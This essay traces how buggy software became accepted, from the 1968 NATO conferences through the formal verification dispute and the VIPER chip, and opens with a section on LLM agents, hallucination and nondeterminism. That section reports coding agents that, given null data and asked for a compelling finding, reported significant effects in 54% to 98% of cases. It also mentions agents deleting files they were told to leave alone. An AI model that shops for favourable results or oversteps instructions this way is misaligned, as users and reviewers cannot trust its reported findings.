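# How society came to accept buggy software, and what that implies for autonomous agents

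## Software faults, autonomous agents and how each goes wrong

A software fault, also called a bug or defect, is a mistake in a computer program. Almost every program that people buy or use contains some. The makers know about some faults at release, learn of others from complaints, and never hear of the rest. Most users treat this as normal. They restart the machine, install the next update and carry on. This tolerance rests on practices that developed from the late 1960s onwards, including testing, certification, contract terms that limit the seller's responsibility, and repair after release. Those practices developed around programs that people wrote line by line. An autonomous agent is a newer kind of software in which a language model chooses each step as it works. Agents also go wrong, but the older practices are less suited to the ways they fail.

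### Faults and failures

Suppose one line of a program divides by (n − 100), where n is a number the user types in. That line is a fault, and it exists from the moment the programmer writes it, even if no one ever enters 100. A failure occurs when a system doesn't do what it should. In this example, the program fails when a user enters 100, because the computer cannot divide by zero and the program stops. A program may contain thousands of faults and seldom fail, because users rarely enter the inputs that trigger them, while one fault in a heavily used part can cause frequent failures. Engineers call a fault that is still in the product at release a residual defect.

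This fault is among the easiest to find and fix. Entering 100 stops the program every time, for every user, so a programmer who reads a complaint can reproduce the crash and trace it to one place in the code. Changing that line and sending out the new version removes the failure for everyone. The fault is also easy to test for, since a tester needs to try 100 only once to learn how the program handles it.

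The example is also easy because nobody disputes that the program shouldn't crash. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. This program may never have had a written one, but an unwritten one is enough to tell that a crash is wrong.

### Language models with tools

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, come from training on a large amount of text. Given some text, the function returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps to build an answer. By itself, this process produces only text.

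An agent gives a large language model (LLM) the means to act. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the parts in more detail. The model does the planning. A layer of software around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into text for the model. Additional software, the scaffold, gives access to particular tools and services. Asked why a web page loads slowly, an agent might first output a request to list the files. The harness runs the request and adds the listing to the text. Later outputs might request opening one of the files, then changing it, then running the tests. The loop continues until the model outputs a closing message.

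Agents that write and run code are the most familiar kind. They appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025, according to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026). How closely people watch them varies a good deal. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how users can set permissions for each tool, allowing every use, approving uses case by case, or forbidding the tool. An agent is autonomous to the extent that it acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

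An agent's program is harder to locate. The harness is ordinary code, but it determines little of what the agent will do. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) treats the agent's prompts, tools, memories, policies and plans together as its "program", and describes that program as only partially specified. Part of it is created during the run, since an agent may revise its memory or instructions, or write new code and execute it.

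### Hallucination

Language models sometimes produce false statements that are as fluent and assured as true ones, which is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

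Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid. The paper shows that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, would misclassify statements. Facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, are easy to judge, so this minimum is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, nothing else in it will reveal the date. The paper estimates how common such gaps are with a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays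 wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Later training could teach the model to output "I don't know" instead, but the usual tests discourage this, which is the second part of the explanation. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little. They propose stating in the question itself a threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model does best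 to abstain unless its answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

Accuracy can mislead when models differ in how often they abstain. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, and it abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, and it abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

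In a later version of the research, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple precaution on four leading models of late 2025. Each model generated two answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14% of questions. Correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution.

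The statistical part of this account is a proof about idealised conditions and does not cover every case. Invented references have been a notorious kind of hallucination, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text; Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to models that store such facts poorly. The part about incentives is more of an inference, because their survey establishes what the tests reward but not how much those rewards affect the behaviour of finished models. Some support comes from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), where a moderate training reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without severe damage to performance, particularly in larger models. Hallucination is not inevitable on this account. A system that answered from a fixed database, did sums on a calculator and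 otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use for most of what people want from a language model.

A hallucination in a chat window misleads the reader, but an agent's harness acts on the model's output, so an invented account number can lead to a payment. An agent can also take a wrong action that doesn't stem from a false statement, such as deleting files the user told it to leave alone.

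### Why the same request gives different results

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in answer to the same question. The simplest cause of such variation is deliberate randomness in how software picks the next token. It usually draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

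Even then, users do not get identical answers in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, traces the variation to the way computers do arithmetic. They store most numbers to a limited count of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions. He repeated the same multiplication of large tables of numbers a thousand times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. This shows that the variation mostly does not come from parallel processors finishing additions in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had supposed was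 the cause.

The answer to a request can depend on what other requests the server is handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and for speed it splits up the additions differently according to the size of the batch. How busy the server is therefore affects the rounding. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

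He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth; then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this sort of variation is not in itself an error. After He replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two early versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

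Adding numbers in a fixed order does not always make a model's output repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also change the output. The effect is greater in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because an early difference has more text to spread through. Agents run for even longer, and their tools add more variation, for example when a web page changes or a search returns its results in a different order.

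### Where the real difference lies

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same result for the same input and starting conditions. Both ordinary software and agents can be deterministic or nondeterministic, though people often say that only ordinary software is deterministic.

Some ordinary bugs do not repeat. If two parts of a program run at the same time and the program fails only when a particular one finishes first, a user who tries again will probably find that it works. Engineers call the cause a transient fault, or a Heisenbug, and such faults are common enough in released software that "switch it off and on again" is reasonable advice. A language model, however, produces the same output when all conditions are fixed, as He's thousand identical texts demonstrate. Gunsilius and colleagues write the result of an agent's work as A(D, Ξ), where A is the whole fixed system with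 its instructions, D is the data it works on, and Ξ is the randomness in the model's replies and the tools' outputs. If Ξ is fixed, the same data lead to the same result.

Barke and Murali say that determinism is not the goal. Ordinary programs have long run on unpredictable machinery, such as the part of an operating system that decides which task gets the processor next, and they work because engineers limit what that machinery may do. This seems right, and it shifts the focus to two things that even a perfectly repeatable agent lacks.

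Agents lack a complete specification, because nobody can write down in advance everything that "deal with my email" requires and forbids. Barke and Murali imagine a rule that an agent must answer any message from a certain sender, unless the address takes no replies. An agent that read the message, leaked a password and then sent the answer would satisfy the rule. Ordinary programs seldom have complete specifications either, so the difference is one of degree. It is a large difference, because a payroll program can do only what its code provides for, whereas an agent with access to a computer can do most of what a person could do at the keyboard.

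An agent can also go wrong without a faulty line of code. Gunsilius and two fellow economists gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. A sound statistical test, chosen beforehand, would report a "significant" effect in about 5% of such cases. The agents reported one in 54% to 98%. An agent could write correct code for a legitimate test and describe it accurately, and the result would still mislead, because the agent had looked at the data before choosing which test to report. Checking the code would not reveal the problem. The economists instead propose rerunning the agent many times on parts of the data, estimating how strongly its choice depends on getting a favourable result, and correcting the reported figure accordingly.

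Repeatability alone is therefore less useful for an agent than for the program that divides by (n − 100). Under fixed conditions, DeepSeek-V3 would have returned the same wrong birthday each time, and a tester could have recorded the error. The tester would still not know what the model returns for another person's birthday, or for the same question worded differently. The maker can retrain the model or add an instruction to its prompt, but either change may also alter unrelated answers, and neither gives the same assurance as a corrected line of code.

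How much this matters depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and the same model may supply both. A setting is high-stakes if a single failure in it can kill or injure someone, or deprive a person of their liberty, livelihood, legal rights or a large sum of money, with no ready way to undo the harm. Aviation, nuclear power and cars are high-stakes, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws its standards for agents from them. Medicine and law are high-stakes too. Models hallucinate most about things that are rare in their training text, and *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that these two fields are full of rare and specialised terms, while the people who consult a model about them often do so because they lack the expertise to check its answer.

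Society came to live with faulty software through particular arrangements for testing, certifying, selling and repairing it. Some of these arrangements may have worked only because failures repeated, engineers could find the fault, and one repair served everybody. We need to work out which arrangements depended on these conditions, and whether the others are enough for an agent whose mistakes could put someone in hospital or prison.

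## 1968 to 1979: a steady error rate becomes normal

In October 1968 NATO's Science Committee held a conference on software at Garmisch in Germany. A second followed near Rome a year later. The published reports consist mostly of remarks by named participants, who openly discussed how many faults users would tolerate. The editors worked largely from notes and papers and used the tapes only to check particular quotations, so the reports are not transcripts.

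### Garmisch and the "software crisis"

More than fifty people from eleven countries came to Garmisch, as the editors Naur and Randell (1969), in *Software Engineering*, record. The organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to provoke, since it implied that programmers still lacked the theory and discipline of other engineers. Europe already had about 10,000 computers, and the number was rising by 25% to 50% a year. IBM had put at least 5,000 person-years into OS/360, the operating system for its new range of computers. (An operating system runs the machine and shares it out among other programs.)

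Participants disagreed about how bad things were. David and Fraser were alarmed that large software seemed bound to fail, because a failure could kill people. Several others worried that the debate dwelt too much on failures. Buxton replied that 99% of computers obviously worked "tolerably satisfactorily", but that the concern was the "sensitive edge", which mattered desperately to society. Hastings, who worked with many OS/360 installations, thought their users were reasonably content, and Kolence saw no crisis in routine programs such as payroll.

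Smith described a trick he had played on the users of JOSS, a system that let many people share one computer from separate terminals. Once or twice an hour at busy times, he pressed a button that put stray bits into the running system. Sometimes the system went down and sent everyone a message as it recovered. Nobody complained, although users had ways to complain and the system did not normally behave like this. Smith concluded that people are fairly comfortable with an unreliable system if it comes back soon and they can quickly recover from errors. This was an informal test on one system whose users could see when something had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to wrong answers that looked right.

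Some engineers planned for faults from the start. Harr's team was building an electronic telephone exchange that was allowed no more than two hours out of service in 40 years. They assumed the program would still contain errors when it went live ("Sure enough, it did") and designed it to keep working despite them. Perlis got a laugh by answering "Seven" when Opler asked how many errors people should accept in a system of a million instructions.

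Haigh (2010) argues in *Dijkstra's Crisis* that the complaints about software at Garmisch came from a narrow group, although later histories often present the meeting as the whole industry's admission of a "software crisis". Of the 53 full participants, 28 had contributed directly to Algol, a programming language designed by an international committee of researchers. No bank, insurer or manufacturing firm that only used computers sent anyone, and nobody there managed a company's application programming. "Software" at the time mainly meant operating systems and compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. The phrase "software crisis" occurs once in the Garmisch report, in an aside by the editors. It became common only after 1972, when the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used it four times in his lecture for the Turing Award, the most prestigious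 prize in computing.

The guest list cannot show whether payroll programs had fewer faults than operating systems. In a longer draft, *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010), Haigh notes that people had complained about computing since the 1950s, but mostly because it failed to meet the wider organisation's goals, not specifically because the software failed. If Haigh is right, most organisations that used computers had no software crisis to recover from.

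### A thousand errors in every release

About sixty people attended the Rome conference in October 1969. In *Software Engineering Techniques*, Buxton and Randell (1970) thought the conference's most important result was exposing how poorly theorists and the builders of large systems understood each other. Dijkstra called the conference "an utterly miserable affair" in *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, a lecture he wrote afterward.

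Buxton and Randell open their section on software quality with a remark by Hopkins about OS/360. He said that each release IBM sent to its customers had about 1,000 errors, and that the number seemed "reasonably constant". Schorr corrected him, saying that it seemed to be slowly increasing.

The number of faults in OS/360 would stay constant only if new ones arrived as fast as programmers corrected the old ones. Hopkins repeated a theory that IBM had a large stock of new features waiting, and that whenever errors fell below 1,000 per release, "which seems to be about the user toleration level", the company added a few more features and the errors went back up. If the theory was right, users' tolerance determined the number of faults, and better programming would have given them more features with just as many faults.

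Hopkins passed this on as hearsay, and perhaps partly as a joke. He also doubted what the figure measured, because it came from error reports. He had heard that users reported little at the start of a release because they had too many problems, and nothing towards the end because the next release would bring new ones. Another suggestion was that the number of reports followed the number of engineers in the field. A steady number of reports could therefore hide a rising or falling number of faults. Kolence's account at Garmisch also fits the theory badly, since he believed that manufacturers under pressure left features out rather than let the software work less well.

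Some of what Hopkins called toleration was probably lack of choice. Manufacturers generally supplied software with the computer at no separate price, so a dissatisfied customer had no payment to withhold for it. Buxton argued at Garmisch that money would be the best way to tell a manufacturer that its software was bad. Galler replied that the typical user was in no position to reject a major system from a large manufacturer.

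The word "bug" also helped make errors acceptable. Hopkins said in Rome that programmers use it to preserve their sanity, because so many "mistakes" would not be psychologically acceptable.

### What testing can show

A program is correct if it meets its specification for every possible input. Testing every input can establish this, but only for very small programs. A program that takes one whole number of 32 bits (binary digits) has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would finish in just over four seconds. With two such numbers there are 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the same computer would need about 585 years. A third number would raise this to about 2.5 trillion years. Dijkstra made the same point with a real machine at his university, which took less than a ten-thousandth of a second to multiply two numbers. Checking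 every possible multiplication would have taken it more than 30,000 years.

Random testing does not solve the problem. If exactly one of those 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs makes the program fail, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it.

In Rome the British computer scientist Hoare said it was easy to prove that exhaustive testing, and even testing by sampling, was futile. He wanted to combine tests with mathematical proof. For a program that adds up a list of numbers, a tester might check that it handles an empty list. A proof would then show that if the program works for lists of one length, it also works for lists one item longer. Together, the test and the proof cover every list. Hoare admitted that such proofs were laborious and expensive, but thought they might be worthwhile for crucial parts of a program. Perlis thought them unnecessary, because much of the complexity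 of programs was spurious and a number of well-chosen test cases would be enough. The next remark in the report is Dijkstra's: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

Hoare and Perlis both wanted a few tests to stand for a great many. This is justified only if the program treats the untested inputs in the same way as the tested ones, and test results alone cannot establish that. For example, if a program divides by (n − 100), a tester who sees only inputs and outputs has no reason to try 100, but one who can read that line does. Dijkstra concluded in his lecture that engineers have to reason from a program's internal structure, and that programmers should therefore write programs simple enough to reason about. He added that large programs need extremely reliable parts. If each of N parts is right with probability p, the whole program is right with a probability of roughly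 pᴺ, so a program with 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% likely to be right has only a 37% chance of being right.

Lucas gave a practical example in which a proof method developed in Vienna had revealed an error in how an IBM compiler allocated storage. Both the compiler's writers and the product testers had missed it. Llewelyn asked how often such obscure errors turned up in practice. Lucas replied that nobody knew, but that even one affected user was enough to trigger a full system update, so the proof was cheaper than the repair. He gave no figures for either cost. Reynolds pointed out that an obscure bug becomes more likely to appear as time passes and more people use the program.

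Llewelyn's question, how often a fault causes a failure, turned out to be the important one commercially, because a manufacturer can tolerate a fault that almost never causes one. Proofs remained a specialist pursuit and came under attack in 1979. In 1996 Hoare himself reconsidered how much software had needed them.

### Testing in the 1970s

If no practical set of tests can show that a program is correct, its makers need other ways to choose tests and decide when to stop.

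One answer was to give the job to separate people. In Rome, Aron distinguished debugging, in which programmers look for errors in their own work, from testing, which deals with problems in the system as a whole. He thought testing needed a group, because no single programmer knew enough about a large system. Testing References' *The Software Testing Timeline* dates the first test team to about ten years earlier, in 1958, when Gerald Weinberg formed one for Project Mercury, the first American programme of human spaceflight. By 1978, when Zelkowitz's *Perspectives on Software Engineering* surveyed the field, testing was a stage of its own between writing a program and putting it into operation.

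Researchers also looked for ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercised a program. Suppose a program makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row. It has 2²⁰ possible paths, more than a million, but only 40 individual outcomes, a yes and a no for each decision. In the best case, two tests are enough to produce all 40. The share of outcomes or lines that the tests reach is called coverage, and a team can set a target for it and know when they have met it. Edward Miller introduced a technique based on the stretches of code between decisions in 1977, and Tsun Chow specified coverage measures for another kind of test in 1978, according to Testing References. However, a test can reach a line without revealing a fault in it. A single test with n = 7 runs the line that divides by (n − 100), so the line counts as covered even though it still fails when n = 100.

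At Garmisch, Nash described regression as "the familiar event where a correction introduces further errors". To catch these errors, programmers rerun the old tests after every change, which is called regression testing. This works well when a program is deterministic, because if a test passed before the change and fails after it, the change almost certainly caused the failure. But d'Agapeyeff estimated that in large on-line systems, testing a change cost almost 100 times as much as making it.

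In 1979 Glenford Myers published *The Art of Software Testing*, often described as the first book entirely about the subject. Myers defined testing as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors" (second edition, extracted in O'Reilly's *The Psychology of Testing*), whereas many developers thought of it as a way to show that a program had none. He argued that people work towards the goal they have, so testers who hope to see a program work will drift towards inputs that it handles well. He wanted testers to assume that a program contains errors, and to count a test as successful when it finds one that someone can fix. Course notes on the third edition (Myers 2012) add that completely testing a complex application is not economically feasible.

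This is good advice for finding faults, but it doesn't tell testers when to stop, because a tester who finds nothing this week may find something next week. Someone has to decide in advance which results will be good enough, and manufacturers were already doing so. Nash explained that a large system had to run a large number of carefully designed test cases successfully before release. Managers plotted the number of successes against a predicted curve, and nobody had to claim that the program was correct. On one major extension to OS/360, they made a forecast in early August, were about two weeks behind it by mid-September and postponed the end date by four weeks. They fell behind again in October and caught up by working overtime.

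Customers needed their own standard for accepting software. Llewelyn and Wickens reported in a paper for the Garmisch conference that most customers accepted software without testing it, and that their contracts often gave them no right to test it. They proposed that a large buyer such as the British government should test each product once, soon after its release, and then check only that each site had a good copy. The plan relied on every copy behaving the same way. There would be four levels of approval, for the manuals, basic availability, detailed facilities and performance, and the buyer could hold back 10% of the price for each. Testing a typical operating system with its accompanying programs would take about 75 person-months and cost roughly £25,000, about half of which the government was already spending.

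One of their options was to require that all the "required" facilities and 70% of the "desired" ones worked, with three months' grace to complete the rest. Approval would mean a reasonably high probability that the average user would find the product usable. This fell well short of requiring correctness, but it was stricter than before for customers who had bought software "almost as an act of faith".

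Official language came to reflect the same aim. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, a survey by Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky for the US National Bureau of Standards, presented testing and analysis as ways to "instill confidence" in a program. A later US Navy standard limited how many problems software could still have at acceptance, using a count of "machine instruction words". That phrase puzzled Cronan (1995), who asked other programmers how to apply the standard in a post titled *DOD-STD-1679A(Navy)*.

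## From 1979: the dispute over proving programs correct

Testing alone could not establish that a program meets its specification. Hoare and other researchers hoped to prove this mathematically, an approach called formal verification. In 1979 three computer scientists argued that formal verification would never work for real software. The dispute that followed helps explain why almost all software reached its users without a proof.

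### A proof of a two-line program

Suppose a program divides a restaurant bill, in whole cents, among a group of people:

    share = total ÷ people, rounded down
    rest = total − share × people

Its specification has two parts. The precondition, which must be true before the program starts, is that total is a whole number of at least 0 and people is a whole number of at least 1. The postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes, is that share × people + rest = total and that rest is at least 0 but less than people. For a bill of 1,000 cents and three people, share is 333 and rest is 1.

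The first half of the postcondition follows from the second line, which defines rest as whatever is left over. The second half holds because the first line rounds down, which means share ≤ total ÷ people < share + 1. Multiplying by people gives share × people ≤ total < share × people + people. Subtracting share × people then gives 0 ≤ rest < people.

This proof covers every possible bill and every size of group without anyone running the program. It depends on people being at least 1, because the first line has no result when people is 0. Anyone who tried to write the proof without that condition would discover the fault, even if they had never thought to enter a zero.

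In lecture slides, Harrison (2008) distinguishes the actual system, a mathematical model of its design, the formal specification and the actual requirements. A proof can show only that the model meets the specification. Much of the dispute was about whether the model matches the actual system and whether the specification matches the actual requirements, which a proof cannot establish.

### Why three critics expected proofs to fail

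In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis accepted that people could prove small programs correct, but asked why anyone believes a proof.

De Millo and colleagues argued that writing down a mathematical proof is only a start. Its author tries it out on colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal, where referees examine it. If it interests other mathematicians, they restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. Any of these steps may reveal a mistake. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. More recently, American and Japanese groups announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group had supported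 the American result. De Millo and colleagues concluded that other mathematicians correct errors, with little help from formal logic, in which every step must follow an explicit rule.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that program proofs would never attract the kind of readers that mathematical proofs do. The proof of even a small program could fill dozens of pages with easy but extremely dull steps. No one would explain it to a friend or borrow an idea from it, so no one would find its mistakes.

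A computer might do the checking, but De Millo and colleagues considered a fully automatic verifier "out of the question". Even if someone built one, a programmer who gave it 300 lines of code and got back 20,000 lines of proof, with the message "VERIFIED", would have to take the result on faith, which could be dangerous. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. Designers who are sure that a system cannot fail leave out safeguards, so a failure does more damage.

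They next argued that real programs were hard to specify. A program for dividing a bill can be specified in one sentence, but the payroll program of the French national railways had to handle more than 3,000 rates of pay, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. The specification of an operating system filled volumes, and nobody believed that it was complete. Someone also had to turn informal wishes into a formal specification, and no proof could show that they had done so correctly. During development, programmers changed both the program and the specification to make them match, so neither was an independent check on the other.

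Real programs also kept changing. Altering a single line could wreck a program unpredictably, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof would survive the change. They also did not think that proofs of small parts could be combined into a proof of a large system, since by one estimate more than half the code in such systems handled error messages and communication with users. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as other engineers did, and to stop wasting effort on perfection.

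The argument about readers drew the most attention, but it fails if a machine can read the proof. The argument about specifications applies whether a person or a machine checks the proof.

### Replies from the verifiers

Communications of the ACM published readers' responses that November under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many readers were delighted with the paper. Richard Hill, who worked for a market research company in Switzerland, could not remember any case in which a proof would have been useful, and preferred "a program with two bugs now" to a perfect one next year. He thought that adequate testing could always find the serious programming errors. He considered wrong specifications worse, because users noticed them only once they had the program, and correcting them often meant rewriting much of the system.

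The longest reply came from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, who compared a verifier with a compiler. Nobody reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces, because programmers have learned to trust it, and they could learn to trust a verifier too. Nor would the length of a proof be a problem for a machine. De Millo and colleagues had mentioned *Principia Mathematica*, a famous attempt to reduce mathematics to logic, which needed three enormous volumes to cover elementary facts. Maurer estimated that a computer running a million instructions a second could check its 1,907 pages in under two hours, assuming 35 lines to a page and 100,000 instructions to check each line.

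Maurer also had an answer to the problem of changing programs. Programmers divide a large program into subroutines, each with its own precondition and postcondition. If they change one subroutine and prove that it still meets its specification, the proofs of the others remain valid. This works well when the parts of a program interact only in ways their specifications describe, which Maurer admitted some common programming techniques made hard to guarantee.

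Maurer largely agreed with the critics about specifications. A program could be correct, in that it met its specification, even if the specification was wrong. A verified program might still send someone a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. In Maurer's words, verification had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". Maurer offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, and conceded that this was not worth the money.

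Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, objected to the idea that a community decides what is true. A theorem either follows from a set of axioms or doesn't, and he did not want "a general election" to decide which. He thought programmers who published a program should have to convince readers that it was correct, as mathematicians do with theorems.

De Millo and colleagues replied that both critics confused algorithms, which are short general methods, with programs. Maurer had described thinking about an 11-line sorting program while driving away from a colleague's office, then rushing back with the missing step of its proof. They doubted that anyone would do the same for a report writer inside an accounting package. They also pointed out that nobody had shown verification to be as effective as even casual testing. The criticism was fair at the time, because the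 verifiers had not yet proved any working commercial system correct.

Forty-two years later, De Millo and Lipton discussed the paper at an online event. Bill (2021), a computer scientist who blogs under that name, reported in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* that they thought the paper had reduced funding for verification and discouraged students from entering the field. In the comments, Bill suggested that the prediction may have been partly self-fulfilling. Neither side gave figures, and at $10,000 for two pages, many customers would have done without proofs anyway.

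### Can anyone prove something about a machine?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea". A year later, Barwise described the argument and the furious response to it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Fetzer agreed with the conclusion De Millo and colleagues had reached, but not with their argument about a lack of readers, because a formal proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it. His own reason was that mathematical proof applies only to abstract things, whereas a running computer is a physical object, which people can know about only through observation. A chip may overheat or have a manufacturing flaw, so no proof can guarantee what a program will do on a real machine. Fetzer believed that trying to give such guarantees could do more harm than good.

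Several verifiers replied that the gap was too small to matter. Bevier, Smith and Young pointed out that a physical AND gate, which should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function. They argued that if this mismatch ruled out useful reasoning about the gate, it would also rule out physics. They saw verification as a science that makes highly accurate predictions about running programs.

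Barwise, a mathematical logician, thought that both sides were partly right but that both had confused a thing with its mathematical model, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. A proof can provide certainty about the model, but how much it reveals about the machine depends on how well the model fits, which people learn mostly from experience. The same is true wherever anyone applies mathematics to the world. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, later wrote to Barwise's column that one might predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove where the satellite will be.

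Computers are among the easier things to model because people design them to behave like mathematical objects. Barwise therefore rejected Fetzer's conclusion that verification had little to offer, and considered it an extremely useful way to improve programs. He was much less confident about modelling the surroundings in which a program works. Many faults in released software came from situations its designers had not foreseen or uses they had not expected. Proving that an air traffic control system does its job would require a good model of the people who use it, and Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

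This assessment seems right. Fetzer was correct that no proof makes a machine certain to work, but engineers can still benefit from removing a large class of errors. The danger is in telling customers that a proof guarantees the machine will work.

### VIPER

The British Ministry of Defence was already facing this problem. Its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment at Malvern had designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses where a failure could kill people, such as in aircraft and nuclear power stations. The designers kept it simple so that mathematicians could analyse it. It had few instructions, and it stopped if it detected an error in its own state. In April 1988 a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

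One advertising brochure offered a formal specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Other promotional material said the design had been proven down to its logic gates, the small circuits that carry out elementary operations.

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University had done the proofs, under a contract that ran from early 1986 to late 1987. The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail, and the plan was to prove that each level agreed with the one above. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explained how far the work had got:

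| Level of description | What it covers | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | The effect of each instruction on the memory and the main registers (small stores inside the processor) | The standard for the levels below |
| Major state | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Complete, but it did not examine the arithmetic |
| Block | The arithmetic unit, instruction decoder, memory and other units, with their connections | Cohn had worked out the behaviour but not finished comparing it with the top level |
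| Gate | The individual logic gates | No formal proof; a designer had checked it by simulation |

Even the completed part of the proof covered less than it appeared to. The two upper levels represented the arithmetic unit with the same undefined symbol, so the proof that they agreed would have held whatever that unit did. The top level also omitted what happens when an operator resets the processor or when the memory fails to respond in time, so a chip could have matched the specification and still reset incorrectly.

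Cohn found minor errors in the models at both upper levels, none of which appeared in the manufactured chips. Cohn had also swapped the names of two lines when translating the designers' block diagram into logic, and derived plausible results from the faulty version before noticing the mistake by chance. The manufacturer seems to have worked from different design documents, and had begun making chips before Cohn started work on the major state level. The proved model and the chip could therefore each contain errors that the other did not.

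Cohn defended verification as vital work but thought that a chip verified only at this abstract level did not yet seem significantly safer than any other in very hazardous uses. Claims like those in the advertisements "could have catastrophic results" if customers took them to mean that the design could not fail.

In July 1990 the trade paper *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in a A$12 million railway signalling project, was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. Windley (1990) passed the article on to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. According to the article, the consultants Computational Logic had written in a report for NASA that VIPER "has not been formally verified" and had listed four deficiencies in its specification. John Cullyer, the project's former chief scientist, had indicated that he agreed with a draft of the report.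 Marconi, which was making prototype circuits, had no commercial orders. The Ministry replied that it was a matter of how one interpreted the words, and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed.

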